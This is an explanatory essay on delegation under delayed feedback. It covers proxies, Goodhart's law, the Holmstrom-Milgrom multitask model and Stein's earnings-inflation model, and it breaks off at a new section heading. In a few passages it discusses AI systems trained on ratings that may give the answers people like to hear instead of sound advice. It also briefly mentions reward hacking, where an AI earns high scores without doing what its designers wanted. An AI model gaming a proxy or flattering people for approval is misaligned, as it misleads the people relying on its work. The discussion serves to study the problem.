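# Delegation and delayed results: why approval on the spot differs from what principals want

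## What makes a task easy or hard to delegate?

Delegation means handing a task to someone else. Economists call the party that hands over the task, and wants it done well, the *principal*. The *agent* is the person, firm or AI system that does the task and responds to the reward on offer. A patient who consults a doctor is a principal, and so is a government that pays a contractor to build a bridge. The two sides rarely want exactly the same thing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the principal-agent problem as arising when the agent's motives differ from the principal's, so that the agent may put those motives first, withhold information or act against the original intent. People still delegate because a skilled agent can be worth having even if he overcharges or rushes the job.

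How hard a task is to delegate depends largely on when the principal learns whether the work was good. A diner knows by the end of the meal, but someone who takes pension advice may wait thirty years. The *feedback delay* is the time between doing the work and learning how good it was. During that time the principal has only *immediate approval* to go on, a judgement of the work made on the day of delivery, before anyone knows its consequences. The *later outcome* is what the work proves to be worth to the principal after those consequences have occurred. Principals who cannot wait for the later outcome often reward a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. Sales and test scores are common proxies, and immediate approval can serve as one too.

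### The laser surgery question

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, which grew out of a 2019 talk by the research organisation's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, illustrates the problem with a person who wears glasses and is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. The person wants an answer that weighs the risks and costs and fits their own preferences. Doctors know the medicine, former patients know what the operation was like, and an AI system may eventually know more than any of them. In the example, these experts care only about the score the person gives their answer, and not about the person. For a human expert, the score might be a fee. For an AI system that learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward, the score is that reward. Ought asks how to arrange the scoring so that these experts help as much as experts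 who did care.

A person might ask two experts whether to have eye surgery. One advises against it because the possible complications outweigh the benefits. The other recommends it because, over ten years, the operation will make up for the money and time it takes. The person can't tell which answer is better but has to score them anyway. The score records immediate approval, while the later outcome is the state of the person's eyes and bank balance ten years on. An expert whose living depends on scores therefore has a strong incentive to give the answer that sounds best during the consultation, which may not be the one the patient will later be glad of.

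Stuhlmüller deliberately starts with a harsh assumption, that experts want only high scores. Real doctors have consciences and reputations, and he grants that we will eventually have to assume more about experts than this. He starts here because a scheme that relies on few assumptions about experts' motives should work for a wide range of experts, human or machine.

Some tasks are easy to delegate even on that assumption. Ought distinguishes *closed tasks*, for which anyone can easily check whether the agent has succeeded, from *open-ended tasks*, in which working out what counts as success is part of the work. Winning a game of Go is closed, since the players can count the territory on the board. Getting Bob to buy a book is also closed, since it's easy to check whether he paid. Finding a book that will help Bob is open-ended, because someone has to work out what he most needs help with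 and which ways of helping he would prefer. A shop assistant on commission can become very good at selling Bob books without getting better at finding ones that help him. Ought draws the same contrast between raising a company's revenue and raising the value it creates for society, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has listed similar pairs of easy and hard goals.

Ought argues that the two obvious ways of checking an expert's work, by its outcome and by the reasoning behind it, both fail for open-ended tasks. The outcome may take years to arrive, ten or more in some of the cases Stuhlmüller has in mind, and may be hard to interpret even then. The person can't check the reasoning either, because they went to an expert for lack of the knowledge or time that checking would take. Ought proposes factored evaluation, which means judging an answer to a hard question through easier questions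 whose answers someone can check.

### Four obstacles

A task can be hard to check for at least four reasons, and all of them apply to the surgery question. The savings and some of the side effects take years to appear. The results also depend partly on luck, so how one patient fares is weak evidence about the advice. The patient lacks the expertise to judge what the doctor says. And the patient may never have decided how much glare at night matters compared with the nuisance of glasses, in which case the goal itself is not yet defined.

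Other tasks have only one of these problems. For example, a contractor might paint a steel bridge and promise that the paint will hold for twenty years. Anyone can recognise rust, luck has little effect on the result, and everyone agrees on what the job was, so the owner's only difficulty is having to wait to see whether the paint holds.

A poker hand is over in minutes and has a clear winner. But as the psychologists Kahneman and Klein point out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), skill in such games improves the odds without guaranteeing that any one attempt succeeds. Someone who stakes a poker player therefore needs a great many hands to judge the player's skill, but doesn't have to wait long for them.

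Buyers who lack expertise can choose badly even when they have plenty of time to inspect a product. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI researcher John Wentworth considers objects in his house, including his keyboard, water bottle and refrigerator. He expects that a thorough investigation of almost any of them would reveal flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers who don't know what to look for don't notice such flaws, so the flaws don't affect sales and the makers have no reason to remove them. Wentworth's claim is an expectation rather than a survey finding, but the mechanism he describes doesn't depend on delayed results.

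Ought uses a great board game as its example of a goal that nobody has defined. "Great" could mean that the game is fun, that it gets people talking, or both, and it's unclear what would count as either. A group can play the prototype tonight and report what they thought of it, but more play won't resolve these questions until somebody decides what the game is for.

These problems have different remedies. Collecting more cases reduces noise but doesn't help a buyer who cannot interpret the results. A second expert can supply the missing knowledge, but the bridge owner will still have to wait twenty years for rust to appear.

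Research on which tasks AI systems learn fastest has identified much the same features that make a task easy to delegate. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His conditions are that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution. It also helps if solutions can be ranked from better to worse. An undefined goal, a late result and a noisy result each violate one of these conditions. Wei's example of a task that fails is coming up with a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Karpathy similarly argues in *Verifiability* (2025) that an AI system can practise a task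 if it can start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each.

Neither list mentions the principal's expertise, presumably because a program does the checking. But somebody had to know enough to write the program, and Wei observes that preparatory work, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests for code, can make a task much easier to check. Tomašev and colleagues give a longer list for delegation in general, with duration, uncertainty, verifiability and subjectivity as separate entries. They also include reversibility, which matters when results are delayed because a client who learns after ten years that the advice was bad is far worse off if nobody can undo its consequences.

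### What quick feedback does for a principal

When results come quickly, a principal can simply pay for each piece of work that succeeds. When results take ten years, the principal must either pay on trust or withhold payment for a decade, by which time dozens of other decisions will have contributed to the result. Economists use the term *agency rent* for the extra that an agent can obtain because the principal cannot observe the work properly. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson list noise in the principal's estimate of the work's value among the factors that determine the size of this rent, and report that complex tasks tend to raise it. Competition between agents also affects the rent, but it protects only a principal who can tell the competitors apart.

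How long that takes is a question with a numerical answer. Suppose that advisers answer yes-or-no questions and that each answer eventually proves right or wrong. One adviser is right 60% of the time and another is only guessing, which makes him right 50% of the time. The client will accept a 5% chance of mistaking a guesser for a skilled adviser, and wants an 80% chance of recognising the skilled adviser when he appears. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency, gives the formula for the number of independent results, n:

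n ≥ [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the guesser's success rate, 0.5, and p₁ is the skilled adviser's, 0.6. The points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80% are 1.645 and 0.842. The numerator is 0.8225 + 0.4125 = 1.235. Dividing by 0.1 gives 12.35, and squaring that gives about 153.

At one result a day, 153 results take five months. At one result every five years they take about 765 years.

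Better advisers are easier to spot, but not soon enough to help a client whose results come slowly. An adviser who is right 70% of the time stands out after 37 results, which takes 185 years at one result every five years. An adviser who is right 55% of the time stands out only after about 617 results.

The only real way around the wait for slow results is to collect many of them at the same time. A client with 153 separate questions, all due to resolve in five years, would have the evidence after five years. A foundation that funds many projects is in a similar position, but its results must also be independent. If 153 investments all failed in the same recession, they are closer to one result than to 153. This approach doesn't help a person considering eye surgery, who has only one result to collect.

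Anyone who screens many candidates will probably also pass some who only guessed, even if the test passes just 5% of guessers. Kahneman and Klein note that people who succeed by luck are prone to an illusion of skill, and they say the financial industry offers many examples.

Quick results also let people improve by trial and error. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) examines how slower results affect this process. Participants ran a simulated service company. A "high road" strategy, with higher pay and heavy investment in a capable workforce, was 50% more profitable than a "low road" of cheap labour and simple tasks, but its costs came before its benefits. An earlier conference paper on this research, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, reports results for 249 people, who had an incentive to find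 the strategy with the best long-term performance. Each played four rounds of 24 simulated quarters, with short or long delays and with or without random noise in the profits.

Long delays pushed players towards the low road, which made their companies perform worse. Noise also lowered performance when delays were short, but made hardly any further difference when they were long. Delay therefore did more damage than noise in this experiment. This was an average effect, however, and players varied widely. Delay, noise and the participants' backgrounds together account for only 7% of the variation in performance.

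In the published paper, managers came to favour quick returns just as other participants did, despite their experience. They were also more confident in their prior beliefs, and did worse than the general participants when those beliefs did not fit the task.

Long delays make learning harder partly because they multiply the possible causes of a result. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (Rahmandad, 2008) showed in simulations that the complexity of learning grows exponentially with the length of the delay. If a manager chooses between two options every quarter and sees the effect ten quarters later, any of 1,024 sequences of choices may have produced it. However, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009) found that some delays do little harm. They simulated four learning rules, from simple to sophisticated, on a task of dividing resources. All four reliably found the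 best solution when delays were short, and they also found it when the learner knew how long the delay was. Learning slowed badly when the learner misjudged the delay. A farmer who knows that an orchard takes years to bear fruit is better placed to learn than a manager who expects a training programme to show results next quarter and cancels it when it doesn't.

### Where a principal's own judgement comes from

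Principals also rely on their own sense of whether work is good, which they develop through quick feedback. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) call a learning environment *kind* when feedback is plentiful and accurate and connects outcomes to the judgements that led to them. In a *wicked* environment, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Their opening example is an early twentieth-century New York physician known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could, by feeling patients' tongues. He was always right because his hands carried the disease from patient to patient, so he got regular, unambiguous feedback that falsely confirmed his skill at diagnosis.

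Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which a person gathers experience with the setting in which the person uses it. Their example is a personnel manager who selects applicants by a test. He sees how well the high scorers perform, but he cannot learn whether the low scorers would have done just as well, because the company never hired them. If the company also gives its new recruits excellent mentors, their performance rises and the test looks better than it is. An environment still counts as kind if the test predicts performance only roughly, as long as the errors are random. When the mismatch is systematic, larger samples may not help at all.

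A principal who judges advice on delivery learns how it looks at the time, but needs to know how it turns out. With 153 later outcomes, the principal could distinguish a real pattern from noise, whereas even ten thousand first impressions would not show how the advice turned out.

Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, and Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, but they agreed that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues to what will happen, and the person must have had a proper chance to learn them through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by the psychologist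 James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, college admissions officers and personnel selectors. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Delay does not explain all these failures. Stockbrokers see prices move by the minute, but Kahneman and Klein argue that public information holds no usable cue to how a stock will do, because the price would already reflect it. Philip Tetlock found that political experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think this is because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast. Faster scoring would therefore not have helped those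 experts much.

Delayed feedback causes a further problem when one person does both quick and slow work, because success at the quick work makes them more confident in the slow work. Kahneman and Klein observe that financial professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They cannot feel the difference between the two, because confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound. For the same reason, a principal learns very little from how confident an adviser sounds.

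### A proxy for nearly everything

People still delegate slow tasks, because nearly every slow task has some quick measure available. The surgery patient can rate the consultation, and the bookshop can count Bob's purchase. A funder who wants the best way to treat cancer can count papers and citations, and Stuhlmüller notes that the researchers have their own reasons to want to look impressive. Ought's example from AI is the Facebook news feed, which it says can be optimised for the time people spend on the page but not for what is most valuable to them.

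Choosing a proxy can be reasonable, as the adviser example shows. Suppose that a same-day rating agrees with the five-year result in 80% of cases, whoever gave the advice. The adviser who is right 60% of the time will then win approval 56% of the time, and the guesser 50%. By the same formula, telling them apart now takes about 428 ratings, or fourteen months at one a day, instead of 765 years. The proxy is worth using, provided the 80% holds.

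It tends not to hold once approval earns the money. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart for a remark he made about monetary policy in 1975, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audit in British universities. An adviser who guesses about surgery but has learned which answers patients like to hear might win approval 70% of the time. He would pass the client's test after 37 ratings and rank well above the honest adviser, who wins approval 56% of the time.

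Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks, the ones at which AI improves fastest, include mathematics, code and time spent watching videos. Watch time and Bob's purchase both meet most of Wei's conditions when treated as goals in themselves. A principal may therefore conclude that a task is easy to delegate when only the proxy is. Within months, the agent earns his rewards, the best performers stand out and their methods improve, but the result that would show whether any of this helped is still years away.

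## Why does rewarding the quick measure harm the slow part of the job?

A large insurance company in the eastern United States wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who received too little complained loudly, while those who received too much often kept quiet. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations they had performed, and writing to ask would have slowed down claims the firm wanted paid within two days. New clerks soon learned an informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

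In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), an update of a 1975 article, the management scholar Steven Kerr describes how Broward County, Florida, paid court-appointed psychiatrists $325 for an examination if they judged an elderly or disabled person incapacitated, but only $125 if they found the person competent. Of 598 cases that began and ended there in 1993, 570 finished with a ruling of incapacity. This doesn't prove that the fee influenced the rulings, since families may bring few cases without good reason, and Kerr offers no comparison with a county that pays the same fee either way. In his university example, society hopes that professors will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for research, which is easier to document than good teaching.

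Kerr argues that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or pretend to, and often do little else. He suggests four reasons why organisations so often reward the wrong thing. Managers like simple numerical standards, and they focus on the parts of a job that are easy to see. Some are privately content with the behaviour they complain about, and some put fairness or morality ahead of results. Delay makes the first two problems worse, because work that takes ten years to show results gives a manager little to count or look at today. Kerr's list of common follies includes firms that hope for long-term growth but reward quarterly earnings.

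He accepts that some employees will care about doing their job well regardless of the rewards. In such cases, he says, the manager is "only a fortunate bystander".

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that such rewards can be wise when an organisation has to serve conflicting goals. A police force officially exists to fight crime but also does much that amounts to social work, and rewarding only the crime-fighting would harm both the force and the public. During the environmental clean-up of Eastern Europe, a government might need to support a badly polluting factory for a time to reach a cleaner economy later. An employee who answers to both a product manager and a functional manager will face demands that nobody can make fully consistent. Boettger and Greer object to Kerr's ideal of an organisation in which "no one needs goodness", and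 would rather train people to handle such conflicts than expect the organisation to remove them.

Rewarding every goal at once can also go wrong. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, simulated organisations whose members all wanted the same things but had to satisfy many weakly related performance measures. They could rarely find a change that improved every measure, so they stopped changing anything. Performance recovered when management gave them a single goal, gave different departments different goals, or changed the goal over time. This is a good argument against scorecards with many measures. But the goals in these simulations were all measurable, and management left some out to keep people focused. A principal who rewards only quick results often does so because he has no measure of the slow ones.

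### Two tasks and one measure

Kerr's account leaves open how strongly a principal should reward the part of a job he can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) answered this with a model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They illustrate it with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher divides effort between teaching the basic skills that the tests cover and encouraging curiosity and higher-order thinking, which the tests don't cover.

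Call effort on the measured task t₁ and effort on the unmeasured task t₂. The principal sees only a signal, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with mean zero and variance s². He pays a salary plus a commission of a₁ on each unit of x. Effort costs the agent C(t₁, t₂), in money terms, and the agent also dislikes uncertain pay, to a degree that the number r expresses. The agent's position is therefore worth

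salary + a₁t₁ − C(t₁, t₂) − ½ × r × s² × a₁²

where the last term is the amount the agent would give up to have a certain income instead of a fluctuating one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom write about tasks that are hard to measure for any reason. Delay is one such reason, because a result that arrives after payday cannot affect the pay. They say their model best fits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. A result that takes ten years to appear can't be measured in that time, so we can call the task that is easy to measure quick and the other one slow.

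The agent adds quick effort until the cost of one more unit, C₁, equals what that unit earns, a₁. Slow effort earns nothing, so the agent adds it only as long as doing more costs nothing, which means the cost of one more unit, C₂, is 0.

These two conditions determine how the agent responds to a higher commission. Let C₁₂ be the amount by which an extra unit of one task raises the cost of an extra unit of the other. Let C₁₁ be the amount by which an extra unit of quick effort raises the cost of a further unit of quick effort, and let C₂₂ be the same for slow effort. When quick effort rises by one unit, slow effort must change by −C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ to keep C₂ at zero. If the two tasks compete for the same energy, C₁₂ is positive and slow effort falls. With slow effort adjusting in this way, the commission must rise by C₁₁ − C₁₂² ÷ C₂₂ to produce one more unit of quick effort.

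The best commission is the one that maximises the joint surplus, meaning the value of the work minus the agent's costs of effort and risk. The salary only divides this surplus between the two parties. If B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of quick and slow effort, then a further unit of quick effort brings in B₁, loses B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂ of slow work and costs the agent a₁. The net gain has to equal the cost of the extra risk, which is r × s² × a₁ × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² ÷ C₂₂). Solving for a₁ gives

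a₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ [1 + r × s² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² ÷ C₂₂)]

The numerator is the value of quick effort minus the value of the slow work it displaces. A noisy signal or an agent who dislikes risk makes the denominator larger, which reduces the commission further.

For example, let the agent's cost be C = t₁² + t₂² + t₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂. The two negative terms mean that the agent enjoys a moderate amount of work and does two units of each task even without a commission. Here C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 2, and C₁₂ is 1. If r × s² is 0.5 and quick effort is worth 10 a unit, the formula becomes (10 − 0.5 × B₂) ÷ 1.75. A commission of a₁ raises quick effort to 2 + 2a₁/3 and lowers slow effort to 2 − a₁/3.

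| Value of a unit of slow effort | Best commission | Quick and slow effort at that commission | Joint surplus at that commission | Joint surplus with fixed pay | Joint surplus with a commission of 5.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.71 | 5.8 and 0.1 | 51.0 | 32 | 51.0 |
| 8 | 3.43 | 4.3 and 0.9 | 54.9 | 48 | 51.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 72 | 72 | 53.0 |

A principal who thinks only about the quick task will choose 5.71. If slow effort is worth 20 a unit, that choice reduces slow effort from 2 units to 0.1 and the joint surplus from 72 to about 53. The principal would have trouble noticing, because the performance he measures nearly triples, from 2 to 5.8. The total value of the work is 60 under either scheme, since the extra quick work exactly offsets the lost slow work. The surplus falls because the agent works harder to produce the same value and bears a fluctuating income, and the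 principal must compensate the agent for both.

A more accurate test would not change the answer in the bottom row, because the numerator is zero however small the noise is. If slow effort were worth more than 20, the formula would give a negative commission, so the principal would be charging the agent for measured output. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an agent who can freely hold back measured output would then do so, so the lowest practical commission is zero.

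These results depend on the sign of C₁₂. If doing one task made the other easier, so that C₁₂ were −1, the best commission in the middle row would rise from 3.43 to 8. Supporters of test-based pay could reasonably argue that a class that reads fluently is easier to teach to think. The dispute is then about whether the two kinds of teaching compete for a teacher's effort, which the model can't be used to determine.

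Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested this prediction in a field experiment in Chinese factories. They offered workers a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality secretly. Workers gave up quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat rate, perhaps because workers already on piece rates had less quality left to give up. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

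### When fixed pay is best

Home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and very disruptive for the household. Commercial construction contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so they can pay for speed without losing quality. A homeowner has no measure of courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and a builder in a hurry will cut back on all three. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that another possible explanation is that homeowners keep changing the design, which would invalidate any deadline.

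Their Proposition 1 describes an extreme version of this situation, in which the job is worthless without the unmeasured work. The builder finds both kinds of work equally tiring per hour, and will willingly work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee. Under a fixed fee he doesn't mind how he divides those hours, so he follows the owner's instructions. Any positive commission on speed gives him a reason to put all his time into speed, which makes the job worthless. A negative commission would make him stop doing the measured work. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

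The earlier example is less extreme because its two tasks are imperfect substitutes. A small commission there diverts only a little effort, and fixed pay is best only when slow work is worth at least 20 a unit. Few real jobs are likely to meet Proposition 1's conditions exactly, but the closer a job comes to them, the weaker the case for even a small bonus.

In both versions, fixed pay works only because the agent does some slow work without being rewarded for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom say so, and note that simpler models can ignore this unrewarded effort because it doesn't affect their results. Kerr's fortunate bystander relies on such effort, and so does a principal who follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice. Boettger and Greer's plan to train people in "goodness" can be seen as an attempt to increase it.

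Under Ought's harsh assumption that experts care only about their scores, this willingness disappears. Without the example's two −6 terms, the agent does nothing on fixed pay, and does only the quick task if he earns a commission on it. Whatever its size, that commission won't get the slow task done, so the principal of such an agent needs some way to reward the slow work itself.

### Letting the agent own the slow result

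One way to protect the slow part of the job is to let the agent keep what it produces. A salesperson, for example, brings in this quarter's orders and also builds goodwill among customers, which may be worth a lot over the years but is very hard to value today. Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 2 compares hiring an employee, whose goodwill with customers belongs to the firm, with hiring an independent contractor, who keeps it.

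If a mixture of selling and building goodwill is better than either alone, the best contract for an employee is a fixed wage, because any commission on sales would draw effort away from goodwill. A contractor already benefits from the goodwill. Without a commission he would spend too much time on it, so the firm must pay him a substantial one to get him to sell. If neither goodwill nor sales varied randomly, contracting with a full commission would achieve the best possible result. The more randomly they vary and the more the agent dislikes risk, the stronger the case for employment.

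Fast food fits this pattern. Companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their outlets at the time and franchised the rest. The two kinds of outlet were otherwise very similar, but franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept everything else, while managers of company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentives tied to sales or profit. In the electronic components industry, Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force was how hard it was to measure individual sales. Anderson also found that in-house sales forces were more common where non-selling work mattered more, including promoting products with a long selling cycle.

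This evidence is only suggestive, since Holmstrom and Milgrom didn't collect it to test their theory and they offer a second explanation for the sales-force pattern. An employer can forbid an employee to sell other firms' products during working hours, but such a ban is harder to enforce on a contractor. The ban makes the employer's work relatively more attractive without any commission. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may serve the same purpose, and they predict that a salesperson on commission will have more freedom to do personal business than an official on a fixed salary.

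Ownership also helps with delay only when someone can own the slow result, and when the agent will still be around to receive it or can sell it at a fair price. The surgery patient's doctor, for example, cannot own a share of the patient's eyesight in ten years' time.

### Putting quick and slow work in different jobs

If an agent neglects one task to spend more effort on another, a principal can give the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom model two identical workers and a large number of small tasks that the principal can divide between them. In their model, it is never best to make both workers responsible for the same task, because each would then bear risk for it. The principal should give one worker the tasks that are easiest to monitor and the other worker the rest. The first works harder and earns strong commissions, while the second has a lighter workload and earns weaker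 commissions. On this view, a school could have one teacher for basic skills, paid by results, and another for higher-order thinking, paid a salary.

Holmstrom and Milgrom call this part of their analysis a first pass and admit that it exaggerates how freely a principal can divide up work. Someone who makes a product usually determines both its quantity and its quality. Advice on surgery is similar, because a doctor gives a recommendation and makes an impression on the patient in the same conversation.

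The result also relies on all tasks being equally tiring, so that a worker loses nothing by specialising. But the agent in the earlier example tires faster of a single task than of a mixture. Suppose the principal has two such agents and slow effort is worth 20 a unit. If both agents do both tasks on fixed pay, the joint surplus is 144. If one does only quick work, at the best commission for that job, which is 5, and the other does only slow work on fixed pay, the joint surplus is 120.5. Here the loss from specialising is larger than the gain from separating the tasks.

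### Why investors who expect the trick don't stop it

In all these models the principal can choose how strongly to reward the quick measure. Shareholders often cannot, because the reward comes from the share price, which investors set by forecasting from current earnings. Managers who care about the price therefore have a reason to raise current earnings at the expense of later ones. Many economists used to dismiss this worry, arguing that investors cannot be fooled systematically and so managers won't bother to try.

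Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that the conclusion doesn't follow. In his model, a company's "natural" earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part, and neither managers nor investors can tell them apart. A manager can secretly raise this year's reported earnings by an amount b, for instance by spending less on looking after clients or charging prices that drive customers away later. Next year's earnings then fall by c(b). The first dollar costs exactly what it would have grown to at the normal rate of return, i, and each further dollar costs more, so the company is worth most when b is zero.

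The company pays out all its earnings as dividends. The manager owns shares, sells a fraction π of them at the market price after each year's dividend, and keeps the rest. Investors put a weight of w on the latest earnings when they forecast future ones. The weight is close to one if changes in earnings tend to last and close to zero if they are mostly noise. An extra dollar of reported earnings raises the forecast for every later year by w dollars, and so raises the share price by w ÷ i. The manager stops inflating earnings when the gain from one more dollar equals its cost to the shares he keeps, which gives the equilibrium condition

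c′(b) = [(1 + i) ÷ (1 − π)] × [1 + (π × w) ÷ i]

Here c′(b) is the cost next year of adding the last dollar to this year's earnings. If the manager sells no shares, π is zero, c′(b) is 1 + i, and he doesn't inflate earnings at all. Suppose instead that the rate of return is 10%, he sells a tenth of his shares each year, and w is 0.5. The right-hand side is then about 1.83, so he will give up to $1.83 next year for a dollar today and turn down any hidden investment that returns less than 83%.

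Investors in the model know all this, so they work out b and correct for it. Suppose natural earnings are $100 a share and c(b) = 1.1b + 0.05b². The condition then gives b = $7.33. Since the manager inflates earnings every year, each year's earnings gain $7.33 but lose $10.76, the cost of the previous year's inflation. The company reports $96.58, less than if he left earnings alone, and investors add back the missing $3.42.

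Suppose the manager stops for a year. He still has to absorb the $10.76 from last year, so he reports $89.24. Investors cannot see that he has stopped, so they add their usual $3.42, conclude that natural earnings have fallen to $92.67, and mark the share price down by $36.67. For each share he owns, the manager loses $7.33 of dividend today and $3.67 on the tenth that he sells, and gains only $8.80 in present value from next year's higher dividend on the nine-tenths he keeps. Per share, stopping leaves him $2.20 worse off, although it makes the company worth $2.44 more.

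Managers therefore keep inflating earnings even when investors know about it. Investors correct for how much they expect a manager to inflate earnings, whatever he actually does in a given year. If he reports honestly, he loses out because they still mark his earnings down, and if they stopped correcting, he would gain by inflating. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would prefer that managers didn't inflate earnings and investors didn't correct for it, but neither can bring this about alone.

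The condition also implies that a better proxy can do more harm. As w rises, investors can infer more about the future from current earnings, so the manager gains more by distorting them. Stein suggests that this is why young technology companies can lose money for years without much damage to their share price, while mature companies face more pressure. The adviser's same-day rating from the previous section has the same weakness, because the more a client trusts the rating, the more reason the adviser has to try to raise it.

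Stein warns that this behaviour is hard to detect, because managers cut investments that outsiders can't see and that don't appear in the accounts a researcher would examine. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, but investors should welcome these announcements even more if managers approve only exceptionally profitable projects. So the rises aren't evidence that managers have no reason to hold back, contrary to the economist Michael Jensen's interpretation.

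Stein discusses the semiconductor manufacturer Analog Devices, which set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in small technology firms. At first those firms' losses didn't appear in Analog's own earnings. A new accounting rule in 1985 changed that, and the subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's in-house research spending continued to grow. Stein acknowledges that a single company proves little and calls for a broader study.

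Anything that lowers π reduces the inflation of earnings. Possible remedies therefore include cash reserves that spare a company from issuing new shares, protection against takeovers, and pay that managers cannot cash in early. Jensen and others would object that pressure from the share price also stops managers from wasting money. Stein accepts that giving managers discretion has advantages and disadvantages, but his model leaves out the wasteful manager Jensen has in mind.

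### When a cut is a sign of strength

In Stein's model, investors learn nothing from the manager's sacrifice, because every manager makes the same one. The working paper *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2022, revised June 2026) describes a situation in which they do learn something from it. A company's share price has fallen. Its manager knows whether the cause is temporary or lasting, but investors don't, and he can't convince them just by telling them. He can, however, cut research and development, which raises reported earnings almost at once because accounting rules treat most of that spending as an expense.

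Sending this signal harms sound companies less than troubled ones. In the model, a company in lasting trouble has lower earnings to begin with, and each further cut does it more damage. Sound companies therefore cut investment further below the level they would otherwise choose. Higher reported earnings make investors more confident, though never certain, that the trouble is temporary. A company with very strong earnings doesn't need to cut, because its earnings already show that it is sound.

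Aghamolla and colleagues tested this with a scandal that began in September 2003, when American regulators started investigating illegal trading at mutual funds, eventually implicating 25 fund families. Investors withdrew their money and the funds had to sell shares, which pushed down the share prices of companies unconnected to the scandal. In 11.2% of 81,574 quarterly observations from 2000 to 2006, a company cut research and either met an analysts' earnings forecast or beat it by no more than a cent. High exposure to the implicated funds raised that probability by 24.9 percentage points. Among exposed companies, research cuts were associated with narrowly meeting a forecast but not with beating it by more than three cents, as the model predicts for companies strong enough not to need the signal.

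Investors seem to have read the cuts as good news. After adjusting for the size of the earnings surprise, highly exposed companies that met a forecast by making these cuts gained an extra 0.9% over the three days around the announcement, while less exposed companies gained nothing extra. The highly exposed companies also outperformed similar companies over at least the next two years, and their research spending gradually recovered. Stein's account predicts no extra gain, because investors would already have allowed for the inflated earnings.

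The long-run comparison is weaker than the announcement result. The similar companies had all missed their forecasts, so the gap may largely show that companies that meet forecasts are in better shape than those that miss them. This fits the view of Aghamolla and colleagues, who think the cuts revealed which companies were in better shape, but the comparison cannot show that cutting research made any company more valuable. They also note that there are many surveys and anecdotes about short-termism, but limited large-scale evidence that it greatly reduces companies' long-term value.

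Their findings make it harder to judge a manager by a single cut, because the company may be sound and only in temporary difficulty. But cuts still do harm in their model. Every company invests less than it would if investors already knew its condition, and managers who care more about today's share price cut more deeply. In the scandal data, too, companies under more pressure to look good in the short term were more likely to meet forecasts by cutting research, and exposure to the implicated funds strengthened the effect.

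## How far do quick ratings and later results diverge in practice?

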